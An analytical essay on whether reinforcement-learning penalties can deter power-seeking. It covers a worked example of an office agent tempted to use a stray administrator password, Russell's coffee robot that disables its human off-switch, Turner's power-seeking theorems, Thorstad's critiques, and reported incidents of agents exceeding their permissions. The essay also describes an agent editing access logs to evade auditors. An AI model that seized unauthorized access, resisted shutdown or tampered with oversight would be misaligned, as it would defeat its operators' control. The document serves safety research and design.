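# Can per-step penalties outweigh long-horizon incentives to acquire power?

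## What is being weighed against what

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent receives a number after each action, and over many attempts its behavior shifts toward whatever brought a high total. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers the method from small problems that fit in a table, through Atari games and Go, to language models, which developers now tune with human ratings or automatic checks on their answers.

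Because total points count, an action that earns none itself can still be worthwhile if it helps later actions earn more. Acquiring money, computing capacity, passwords or freedom from interruption often helps in this way. These are all forms of power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from the agent's current situation. To discourage this, a designer can impose a per-step penalty, which subtracts points whenever the agent acquires or uses such power. The penalty applies to single actions or moments rather than to the outcome of the whole task. Such penalties are easy to write but also easy to misjudge, because the designer compares the penalty with the points for one step of ordinary work, while the gain from power arrives in small amounts over everything the agent does afterwards.

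### An agent in an office

Suppose a company has an agent reconcile a year of invoices across a dozen departments. The agent earns one point for each invoice it clears. It averages 0.5 invoices per step because it often has to wait for a department to approve access to a file. Early in the job, it finds an unprotected administrator password and has a single chance to use it. With the password, it could take access rights that nobody gave it, skip the waiting, and clear 0.6 invoices per step.

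The figures are illustrative, but the situation is plausible. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in 10 of 122 evaluations in late July 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). These were deliberately permissive cybersecurity tests, so we can't use the count to estimate how often such actions occur in ordinary office work.

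The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies the states the agent can be in, the actions available to it, the probability that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and the reward for each action in each state. Here a state would record which invoices remain, which access requests are pending and whether the agent holds administrator rights. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Since the reward also depends only on the state and the action, a designer can penalize the agent for holding administrator rights only if the state records that it holds them.

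A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps in this case, the effective horizon. This is a rule of thumb, since with steady rewards about 37 percent of the return still comes from later steps. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the effective horizon more strictly, as the number of steps after which the rest of the return cannot exceed a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 percent of the largest possible return,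 γ = 0.99 gives 459 steps.

Two more quantities put numbers on situations and choices. The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s onward under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state at once. As Chi and colleagues note, at least one such policy always exists and needs no randomness. Its Q-values, which carry a star, obey an equation that goes back to Richard Bellman:

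Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V*(next state)]

where E stands for the average over the possible next states. Through this equation a later benefit reaches back to the act that secured it. Whatever the administrator rights will earn in future raises the value of the state in which the agent holds them, and that raises the Q-value of taking them, though the taking itself earns nothing.

If the office work goes on indefinitely, the return without the rights, at 0.5 points per step, is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, and the return with them is 60. Taking the rights uses up one step, so the Q-value of taking them is 0 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, compared with 0.5 + 0.99 × 50 = 50 for ignoring the password. The difference of 9.4 points is the return advantage of power, which is the extra return the agent can expect from acquiring power, before any penalty.

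### The inequality

A penalty makes it optimal to leave the password alone when

expected total penalty > return advantage of power.

"Total" covers every penalty that follows from the choice. The designer may impose an acquisition penalty, applied once to the action that gains power, or a holding penalty, applied at every step while the agent has it. A holding penalty of 0.05 per step adds up to 4.95 over the discounted future, almost as much as an acquisition penalty of 5. "Expected" accounts for the probability that a penalty is applied. If a monitor detects one in four acquisitions, a penalty of 20 has an expected value of 5. The agent discounts penalties at the same rate as rewards, so later penalties count for less.

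The agent would still come out 4.4 points ahead by taking the rights, even though a five-point penalty is ten times what an average step of honest work earns and would seem severe to someone reading the reward function. The break-even penalty, at which both choices give the same return, depends on how much reward power brings and for how long, and neither can be determined from the reward for a single step.

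The inequality has to hold for every way of taking the rights, because an optimal policy will use whichever gives the highest return after penalties. Suppose R(π) is the expected return of policy π from the task, C(π) is its expected discounted penalties, and π₀ is the best policy that leaves the password alone. If π₀ incurs no penalties, the condition is that C(π) > R(π) − R(π₀) for every policy π that takes the rights. The condition fails if the designer penalizes the obvious route enough but overlooks another whose penalties are too small.

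Textbooks tend to leave the size of the penalty open. Bista describes drones that serve as flying phone masts, with a reward that adds up service quality and subtracts weighted penalties for energy use, collisions and rule violations. He warns that the learned policy may break the constraints if the safety penalties are too weak. The inequality determines how strong the penalties must be, at least for an optimal policy.

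### The exchange of 2019

The best-known argument over such penalties took place on Facebook. In September 2019 Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at the company, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece in Scientific American, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, and that humans have this drive because of their evolutionary history, which machines do not share.

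*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the thread that followed when LeCun shared the piece. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, illustrated it with a toy Markov decision process (MDP). A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may, with some small probability, switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution is to press the button, even though the model includes no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

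The arithmetic supports Russell's claim, with one qualification. If the coffee is 20 steps away and the human has a 1 percent chance of intervening at each step, the robot succeeds about 82 percent of the time if it doesn't press the button and always if it does. Pressing is therefore worth 0.18 of a coffee. Russell said the result holds however small the probability, but that is strictly true only if pressing the button carries no penalty. If pressing takes a step and the robot discounts delayed rewards, removing a small enough risk isn't worth the delay.

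LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguard terms in its objective. He compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would leave out the brakes. His stronger argument was that designers can change a machine's objective directly, which nobody can do with a human being or a corporation, and can add new terms when unforeseen behavior turns up. Part of the objective could be trainable, so that handlers teach the machine to behave without rewriting code. He also observed that once the coffee has arrived, the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself. LeCun is right about Russell's MDP, because the button can never gain the robot more than one coffee, so any certain penalty worth more than one coffee outweighs that gain.

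Russell's argument is strongest outside the toy example. He was criticizing what he called the standard model of AI, in which designers fix an objective in advance and a machine optimizes it. The machine may damage anything they leave out of that objective, and a more capable optimizer finds more of what they left out. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier, Russell took this as proof of his point, since competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions and corrected it only afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer and the thread's informal moderator, added that smarter agents can more easily exploit a gap between the stated and intended objectives, and that the damage grows with their power.

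Neither man said how large the safeguard term should be, or whether the robot would incur it once, at every step, or only when somebody noticed. Russell came closest in a remark on pollution, where he wrote that regulators can measure and tax emissions, but that the harm from manipulating people's preferences is very hard to assess and therefore to tax. LeCun's analogies to laws and fines raise the same difficulty without resolving it. A penalty worth two coffees is ample for a robot that fetches one cup, but it may be trivial for a robot that works every morning for ten years and has a button that permanently disposes of the human.

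LeCun's later writing makes the missing number more important. His design for autonomous machines, as quoted in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, has an agent whose ultimate goal is to minimize an "intrinsic cost" over the long run, with basic drives hard-wired into that cost. If a safeguard is one term in such a sum, it competes with everything else the agent stands to gain over the same long run, and the inequality applies to it directly. (A guardrail that forbids an action outright works differently, as a limit and not as a price.)

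By October 2026 LeCun had shifted his emphasis from the system's objective to the sandbox containing it. Asked about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such events are "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked and the sandboxes meant to hold them were leaky. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, disputed that the system had simply followed instructions, telling Scientific American that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. The penalty for an action matters a great deal unless a sandbox reliably prevents that action.

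### The best policy and the trained policy

Russell and LeCun disagreed in 2019 partly because they treated two questions as one. Russell was describing the optimal policy of an MDP, while LeCun was at several points describing trained systems. LeCun objected that AI systems of the time learned in advance to optimize an objective and then carried out their task without consulting it again. He also held that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than hard-wired objectives do. This second claim is wrong for optimal policies, because a point of return counts the same whether it comes from a safeguard term or from the later use of a password. It could well be right for trained systems, but that can only be determined by experiment.

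Later formal work took up Russell's question. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites the dispute as part of its motivation. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The paper notes that the theorems cover optimal policies in finite MDPs, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. Philosophers have since disagreed about how much the results show. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, holds that neither these theorems nor the informal arguments establish a thesis strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the idea contains some truth, but points out that the theorems assume an agent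 that maximizes, or was trained to maximize, a discounted sum of rewards.

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the theorems, later criticized the inference from optimal policies to trained ones. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the trained network need not pursue reward. The classical guarantees that learning ends in an optimal policy require conditions that real training does not meet, such as trying every action, however disastrous. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the caution for current frontier systems, where it is an open empirical question whether they represent being shut down as undesirable.

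The office agent's learned behavior can differ from what the inequality predicts in either direction. If the agent tries the password early in training and immediately loses 5 points, it may learn to avoid the password long before it discovers that the rights are worth 9.4. The penalty then works even though it fails the inequality. If the agent never encounters a stray password in training, the penalty for using one never enters an update, however large it is. What the agent does when it finds a password at work then depends on what it learned from other obstacles, so it may take the rights even if the reward function satisfies the inequality.

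Turner and colleagues say the optimal policy is still worth calculating because the field is trying to bring learned policies closer to it. If a penalty deters an agent only because the agent has not yet discovered what the rights are worth, better training may make the penalty ineffective.

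## How much return power can bring

The administrator rights in the office example are worth 9.4 points to an agent that earns its reward by clearing invoices. If the company rewarded it for drafting contracts, the same rights might be worth more, or nothing. Instrumental convergence is a claim about goals in general, so Turner and colleagues needed a measure of power that doesn't depend on any single goal to examine it.

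### Power as average value

Their measure, which they write as POWER, starts from V*(s), the value of state s under an optimal policy. They average this value over a distribution of reward functions, each standing for a different goal:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer influence that reward. Under any policy, the discounted visits to all states add up to 1/(1 − γ), so values tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor in front removes this effect of the horizon, which makes POWER an average reward per future step. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

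Suppose the office agent has finished the invoices and can either shut down for good or go to a waiting state, from which it must choose payroll or purchasing and stay there. Let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After shutting down, the agent receives the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2 across reward functions, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. From the waiting state, the agent chooses the department with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so the waiting state has a POWER of 2/3. With n departments it would be n/(n + 1), so a third department raises it to 3/4 and a hundredth adds almost nothing.

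At the fork, POWER depends on γ. When γ is close to 0, the agent in effect compares the rewards of two states, shutdown and waiting, and POWER is about 2/3. When γ is close to 1, the stop in the waiting state hardly matters, so the agent is in effect choosing among three final states, and POWER is about 3/4.

### Counting goals

The same fork shows how the theorems work. Suppose γ is close to 1 and the rewards of the three final states are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the departments has it in the other four, so twice as many orders favor staying on. Turner and colleagues use the same kind of count to define "most" precisely. They take any reward function and count the rearrangements of its rewards among the states that favor each action. Under the theorems' conditions, at least as many rearrangements favor the action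 that keeps more options open as favor the alternative. This holds for every reward function, so they don't have to assume that rewards are independent or uniform.

The conditions require a symmetry in which the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after the other. That is, swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set of futures into part of the larger one. Every reward function that favors the smaller set then has a partner, with the rewards swapped, that favors the larger. The version that holds at every discount factor also requires that the agent can reach each region only by taking the matching action at the fork. Few environments meet these conditions exactly.

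Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable version for agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, the limit as γ approaches 1. This version requires a match only between the situations in which the agent can settle permanently. Shutdown is one such situation, and most tasks offer many more. If the video game Pac-Man had arbitrary rewards instead of its usual score, running into a ghost would lead only to a single "game over" screen, while avoiding it would leave thousands of outcomes within reach. Most rearrangements of the rewards therefore favor avoiding the ghost.

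The paper gives several limits on its results. Irregular randomness in the environment can destroy the match between futures. The average-reward theorem shows where optimal policies tend to end up, but not how they get there. An appendix describes an environment in which gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, which a few very high values can raise. The paper presents the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense as a conjecture.

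*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. The counting argument requires only a decision procedure that can be redirected by rearranging its goal, a property called retargetability. If each goal that leads to shutdown has n distinct rearrangements that lead elsewhere, then at least n times as many goals lead elsewhere.

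Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. After 1,000 steps, far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room than if it has stayed, so a procedure that aims for the highest-reward screen leaves the room under most reward functions. DQN, an early deep learning agent, explored too poorly to leave the room under any reward in their setup, so nobody could redirect it to other rooms. They speculate that better training methods are easier to redirect, and that power-seeking will therefore become more common as methods improve. However, their condition is so broad that even a procedure that picks its final screen at random satisfies it, because most of the possible screens lie outside the first room.

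### Why a count is not a size

None of these results shows how much return power brings. If rewards in the fork example vary only between 0.49 and 0.51, two thirds of reward functions still favor staying on when γ is close to 1, but the difference in POWER between the waiting state and the shutdown state shrinks from 0.167 to 0.0033. Multiplying by γ/(1 − γ) converts a difference in POWER into return. At γ = 0.99, the waiting state is worth 16.5 points more than shutdown on average with the original range of rewards, and 0.33 points more with the narrow range. Turner and Tadepalli's multiplier n doesn't show the size of the gain either, because goals may favor power by a million to one even if each goal that favors it gains only a thousandth of a point.

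*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes a different approach, modeling choices as decision trees, but its results have a similar limit. It proves that an agent with a random goal almost surely prefers a position that widens its possibilities in every direction, but makes no claim about how much more likely agents are to choose more power over less in other cases. It also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents choose.

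Which of two positions gives an agent more power can depend on the agent's goal. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 60 percent, leaving the others at 20 percent each. An agent that likes all but one of the outcomes does better in the first position, which guarantees it an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 60 percent instead of 50.

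### The value of a lasting gain

For a known reward function, the size of the gain is a matter of adding up a series. Suppose power raises the agent's reward by δ at every step, starting one step after it acquires the power. The extra return is

δγ + δγ² + δγ³ + … = δγ/(1 − γ)

This comes to 99δ at γ = 0.99 and 999δ at γ = 0.999. In the office, δ is 0.1, so the rights bring 9.9 points at γ = 0.99, or 9.4 after subtracting the half point the agent gives up to take them.

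That small loss equals the gain from taking the rights at γ = 5/6, an effective horizon of six steps. With a shorter horizon, the rights aren't worth taking even if nobody objects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes the same effect in systems that can influence their users, where the benefits of influence over a short horizon may be smaller than its opportunity cost.

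Power often helps to gain more power. Administrator rights might let the agent automate some approvals, which frees time to automate others. If the gain grows by a fraction g at every step, each term of the series is γ(1 + g) times the one before, and the total is

δγ/(1 − γ(1 + g))

With γ = 0.99 and growth of 0.5 percent per step, the total is about 196δ, roughly double the value of a constant gain. With growth of 1 percent, it is 9,900δ. Once γ(1 + g) reaches 1, the terms stop shrinking and the sum has no finite value. This happens at growth of just over 1 percent per step when γ = 0.99, and just over 0.1 percent when γ = 0.999. A negative g can represent the risk that the agent loses the power again, since a 1 percent chance of losing it at each step has the same effect on the expected total as a gain that shrinks by 1 percent per step.

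No real gain grows forever, and a bounded reward rules it out. If the reward at every step lies between r_min and r_max, the returns of any two policies differ by at most

(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

because the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) and none of them can differ by more than the full range. If the office agent can clear at most one invoice per step, the cap is 100 points at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. It already earns half the maximum honestly, so power can never add more than half of that. A designer can work out the cap without knowing what forms power might take, which makes it useful as a worst case when choosing a penalty, though it may be far above any gain the agent could really achieve.

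The table applies these formulas to the office, starting from a gain of 0.1 points per step and omitting the half point the agent gives up to take the rights. In the last row, growth stops when the gain reaches 0.5, because the agent then clears an invoice at every step.

| How the gain develops | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 99.9 |
| Stays at 0.1, with a 1% chance per step of losing the rights for good | 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
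| Grows 0.5% per step without limit | 0.9 | 19.6 | no finite value |
| Grows 0.5% per step up to 0.5 | 0.9 | 17.7 | 427 |

At γ = 0.9, growth and loss make almost no difference because the agent discounts the future so steeply. At γ = 0.999, they matter more than anything else. The 1 percent risk of losing the rights at each step removes about nine tenths of their value, because the agent can expect to keep them for only about 100 steps of a 1,000-step horizon. A company that reliably finds and revokes stray access rights therefore greatly reduces the incentive to acquire them, even if it never penalizes the agent for doing so.

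### Planning horizon in gridworlds

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, measured how POWER depends on the horizon in gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between squares. He drew random rewards for the squares, computed the optimal policy for each draw, and averaged the results. *The Veto Variable* credits his software, POWERplay, with making these incentives measurable and reproducible.

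In one of Harris's mazes, a short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at every junction, less in corridors and least at dead ends, because only the squares within immediate reach mattered. For a far-sighted agent, POWER was concentrated around a few squares near the center of the maze. A junction at the edge, ten or more steps from the far corner, now had less POWER than one from which every square was within seven steps. Harris varied the discount factor γ from 0.01 to 0.99 to trace this shift and found the same pattern in a larger grid of 220 squares.

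In the animation of the sweep, the colors run from the lowest to the highest POWER within each frame, so the bright central squares show where POWER is greatest but not how much greater it is. A result of Turner and colleagues implies that the differences are small, even for far-sighted agents. If an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, no square in Harris's maze can therefore fall more than 0.07 below the central junction, or about seven points of return, because an agent in the wrong place can walk to the right one. Differences can be much larger when a choice is hard to reverse, such as shutting down for good or passing up the only chance to use a password.

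Contrary to Harris's claim, POWER does not always rise with the horizon. It does in his grids, where the agent can stay on any square. But in an example from Turner and colleagues, one state has a neighbor that the agent can visit only every other step, and that state's POWER falls from 2/3 when γ is close to 0 to 7/12 when γ is close to 1.

### Thorstad's objections

In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad separates three claims that often share the name "instrumental convergence". Goal Realization is the claim that things like power would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue things like power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the theorems concern only keeping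 options open and avoiding shutdown. Following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

This is right as a reading of the theorems, and Turner and colleagues concede much of it by using the label "conjecture". There is some evidence for the missing step. When Harris put two agents with unrelated goals in the same gridworld, they still tended to compete for useful positions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that the prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost every goal. According to the same paper, the thesis probably predicts relatively little in a world of many strong rivals.

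Thorstad's sharpest objection is that we learn little about an agent's actual values from the fact that most rearrangements of them would favor avoiding shutdown. He uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes the related objection that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some rearrangements are more likely than others, but reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Later theorems, mentioned in *The Veto Variable*, count only goals compatible with the agent's training.

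He also tries to show that the theorems lead to an absurd conclusion. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. He argues that either the danger has an absurdly easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as equivalent, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behavior.

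The second conclusion is better, and the gain formulas still hold under it. The office agent earns nothing in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contains, because there are no invoices to clear there. Its loss from going there depends on the rewards it could earn outside, not on the number of states.

In a 2024 paper, Thorstad also finds it odd to imagine an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why it shouldn't. In 2026 he raised a version of this point with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by asking whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It answered no and gave sound moral reasons. This shows that the model can state the objection, but its behavior in a task where harmful shortcuts raise its score would be stronger evidence.

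Thorstad draws a comparison with human beings. Money would serve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. In an MDP, values like these are further terms in the reward function, and they keep the agent from taking power only if they outweigh the gain. An agent whose aversion to unauthorized access is worth 50 points would leave the administrator rights alone for a gain of 9.9 points but take them for a gain of 427.

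## How large a fixed penalty must be

A one-time penalty deters the office agent only if it matches all the reward the power will ever bring. If the designer instead penalizes the agent at every step, each penalty mostly has to match the reward the power brings in that step.

### Charging for the act

Suppose the agent needs k steps to acquire the rights and the designer charges c points for each of them. If the job lasts T steps and there is no discounting, the agent pays kc and then gains δ on each of the remaining T − k steps. The two sides are equal at

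c* = δ(T − k)/k

With a gain of 0.1 per step and five acquiring steps, the break-even penalty is 19.9 points per acquiring step for a job of 1,000 steps and 199.9 for a job of 10,000. A designer who chose a penalty of 25 because it worked on the shorter job would need one about eight times as large for the longer job.

The same formula applies partway through a job if T counts only the remaining steps. A penalty of 10 points per acquiring step is too small at the start of a 1,000-step job but large enough once fewer than 505 steps remain. Tests that offer the agent a password late in a task can therefore make a penalty look stronger than it is.

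If the work goes on indefinitely and the agent discounts, the acquiring steps cost c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) and the later gain is worth δγᵏ/(1 − γ), so

c* = δγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ)

If acquiring the rights takes five steps, the penalty per step must exceed 1.94 points at γ = 0.99 and 19.9 at γ = 0.999. If it takes one step, the penalty must exceed 9.9 and 99.9 points, respectively. These figures ignore the work the agent misses while it acquires the rights. In the office example, the agent loses half a point this way on each acquiring step. This loss has the same effect as a penalty, so the designer can subtract 0.5 from each figure.

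An agent penalized for each action can reduce its total penalty by taking fewer actions. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 25 points per acquiring step on a 1,000-step job and expects the agent to need five. The total penalty of 125 points exceeds the gain of 99.5. But if the agent writes a script that collects all the rights in one action, it loses only 25 points and gains 99.9. The penalty for one action must therefore be at least as large as the most a single action can gain, or increase with the amount of power the action adds.

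### Charging for possession

A holding penalty of p reduces the gain on every step from δ to δ − p, so the total becomes

(δ − p)γ/(1 − γ)

The discount factor affects the size of this total but not its sign, so a holding penalty above δ makes the rights a loss at any horizon. In the office, that penalty must be just over 0.1 points per step, about a fifth of what the agent earns in an average step of honest work. At γ = 0.999, an acquisition penalty would have to exceed 99 points to have the same effect.

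But the gain of 0.1 is an average, and an agent that can give up the rights and take them back may be able to hold them only when they are useful. Suppose they are worth 0.5 points on one step in five, when a missing approval blocks the work, and nothing on the other four. With a holding penalty of 0.15, keeping the rights all the time loses an average of 0.05 points per step, but holding them only on the useful steps gains 0.35 points on each of those steps. To rule this out, the penalty has to exceed 0.5, the largest gain on any single step, unless taking the rights back also loses the agent points.

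A constant penalty can also fall behind a gain that compounds. If the gain grows by a fraction g at every step, the break-even holding penalty is

p* = δ(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 + g))

At γ = 0.99 and growth of 0.5 percent per step, the required penalty is 1.98δ, or 0.198 points in the office. With a penalty of 0.15, the agent would lose points for about the first 80 steps and more than recover them afterwards. At γ = 0.999, the gain grows faster than the agent discounts it, so no constant penalty is large enough if the growth never stops. If growth stops once the gain reaches 0.5 points per step, a constant penalty of 0.5 is enough at any horizon. A designer who doesn't know where growth will stop can make the penalty grow with the agent's power, but then has to measure that power.

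### Taking the power away

Suppose auditors find and revoke the rights with probability q at each step. The growth formula with g = −q gives the expected gain:

δγ/(1 − γ(1 − q))

With q = 0.05 and γ = 0.999, the gain falls from 999δ to about 19.6δ, or from 99.9 points to 1.96 in the office example. Making the agent more far-sighted hardly raises the gain. The agent keeps the rights for only 20 steps on average, so the gain cannot exceed δ/q, or 2 points. The five-point acquisition penalty that was too small in the original example is now more than enough. It is still enough if the agent can take the rights again after losing them, because the agent incurs the penalty each time.

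Revoking the rights also removes most of the benefit of compounding. With growth of 0.5 percent per step, the gain at γ = 0.999 is 21.6δ, whereas without the auditors it would be infinite. But revocation alone doesn't deter the agent, which still gains almost 1.5 points after subtracting the half point it gives up to take the rights. To deter it without a penalty, the auditors would have to find the rights with a probability of about 0.2 per step.

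The designer could instead fine the agent F points whenever the auditors find the rights. The expected penalty for each step of possession is then qF, so the fine works like a holding penalty. F must exceed δ/q, which is again 2 points and doesn't depend on the horizon.

This assumes that the agent can't interfere with the auditors. If administrator rights let it edit the access log, and the chance of discovery falls to 0.001 per step, the gain at γ = 0.999 rises to about 50 points and the necessary fine rises to 100.

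The table compares break-even penalties in the office, again omitting the half point per acquiring step.

| How the designer charges | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, for a single acquiring step | 0.9 | 9.9 | 99.9 |
| On each of five acquiring steps | 0.14 | 1.94 | 19.9 |
| On every step of possession | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| On every step of possession, if the gain grows 0.5% per step without limit | 0.105 | 0.198 | none is large enough |
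| Once, if auditors revoke the rights with probability 0.05 per step | 0.62 | 1.66 | 1.96 |

### Safe value functions

These calculations require an estimate of the gain. Researchers in control theory and safe reinforcement learning have proved results that require less information, though for a different kind of danger. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that must never enter a set of failure states. One example is a robot that drives along a shelf and breaks if it falls to the floor. Once the robot has gone over the edge, it can no longer avoid failure, although it hasn't failed yet. The viability kernel is the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure forever, which in this example is the shelf itself.

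The designer subtracts a penalty p when the system reaches a failure state. "Safe Value Functions" proves that some finite p, and every larger one, makes every optimal controller safe, meaning that it keeps the system inside the viability kernel. These controllers also achieve the highest return that any safe controller can.

The proof compares values inside and outside the kernel. A controller that stays inside never pays, so its value doesn't depend on p. Outside, the theorem assumes that failure follows within at most m steps. Every controller there pays at least pγᵐ in discounted terms, and its value falls without limit as p grows. Eventually even the best value outside is so far below the worst value inside that no reward for crossing the boundary can make up the difference. This is certain once p exceeds

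p* = [R_U(1 − γᵐ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γᵐ

Here R_U is the highest reward in any state outside the kernel, and V_min is the best safe controller's lowest value inside it. R_out is the highest reward for a step that ends outside, and R_in is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside.

The threshold is an upper bound in general, but it is exact in the shelf example. The robot loses one point per second on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and gains one point per second while it falls. Suppose crossing the shelf takes 5 seconds and falling takes 1 second. If the robot discounts so steeply that a reward loses 63 percent of its weight in 0.2 seconds, the penalty for breaking must exceed 59 points, because the impact lies far beyond the robot's horizon. If the same loss of weight takes 1 second, the threshold drops to 4.4 points. If it takes 5 seconds, the threshold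 rises slightly to 5.0 points, because the points lost while crossing the shelf count for more.

The task reward can matter as much as the delay. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a point only for resting at its target position, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns a point for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty must reach 111 points, because the satellite can collect rewards while heading toward failure. Penalizing high speeds and thruster use also raises the threshold, to 136, because it lowers the value of some safe states. If a company charged the office agent for each step spent waiting for approval, it would cause a similar problem, because the rights would then be worth more.

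In the basic version of the theorem, failure ends the task, but an agent that takes administrator rights keeps working, and does so faster than before. Massiani and colleagues note that the result extends to this case if the penalty is large enough to offset whatever the agent can earn after failing. That amount is finite when rewards are bounded and discounted.

The guarantee also depends on the agent always choosing its best action. Many training algorithms give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random, which helps it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that with such a bonus, no finite penalty makes the optimal policy entirely safe. Every action keeps some probability, in proportion to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value and α is the weight of the bonus. But above a finite threshold, the most likely action is the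 same as under a strict ban, and larger penalties bring the whole policy as close as the designer wants to the policy under that ban.

Suppose α = 1 and the randomness bonus is worth the same whichever choice the office agent makes. If the penalty makes using the password 5 points worse than honest work, the agent still uses it in about 0.7 percent of encounters, so it has nearly an even chance of using it at least once in 100 encounters. Reducing the rate to one in a million requires a difference of 13.8 points, so the acquisition penalty would have to be about 23 points, compared with 9.4 for an agent that never chooses at random. Each further tenfold reduction requires only another 2.3 points.

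### When the charge comes late

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a simpler threshold that depends on the delay between an action that makes harm inevitable and the harm itself. Its example is a car going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The engineer has to list the violations, such as collisions, but not the earlier states that make them inevitable. The theorem assumes that a violation occurs within H steps of becoming inevitable.

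An agent that commits a violation stays in the unsafe state forever. It earns nothing more from the task and pays C at every step, which comes to C/(1 − γ) from the moment it arrives. To find a sufficient C, Thomas and colleagues compare the best case after an unsafe action with the worst case after a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn the maximum reward r_max for H steps before it starts to pay. After a safe action, it can at worst earn the minimum reward r_min forever. The safe action is always better if

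C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

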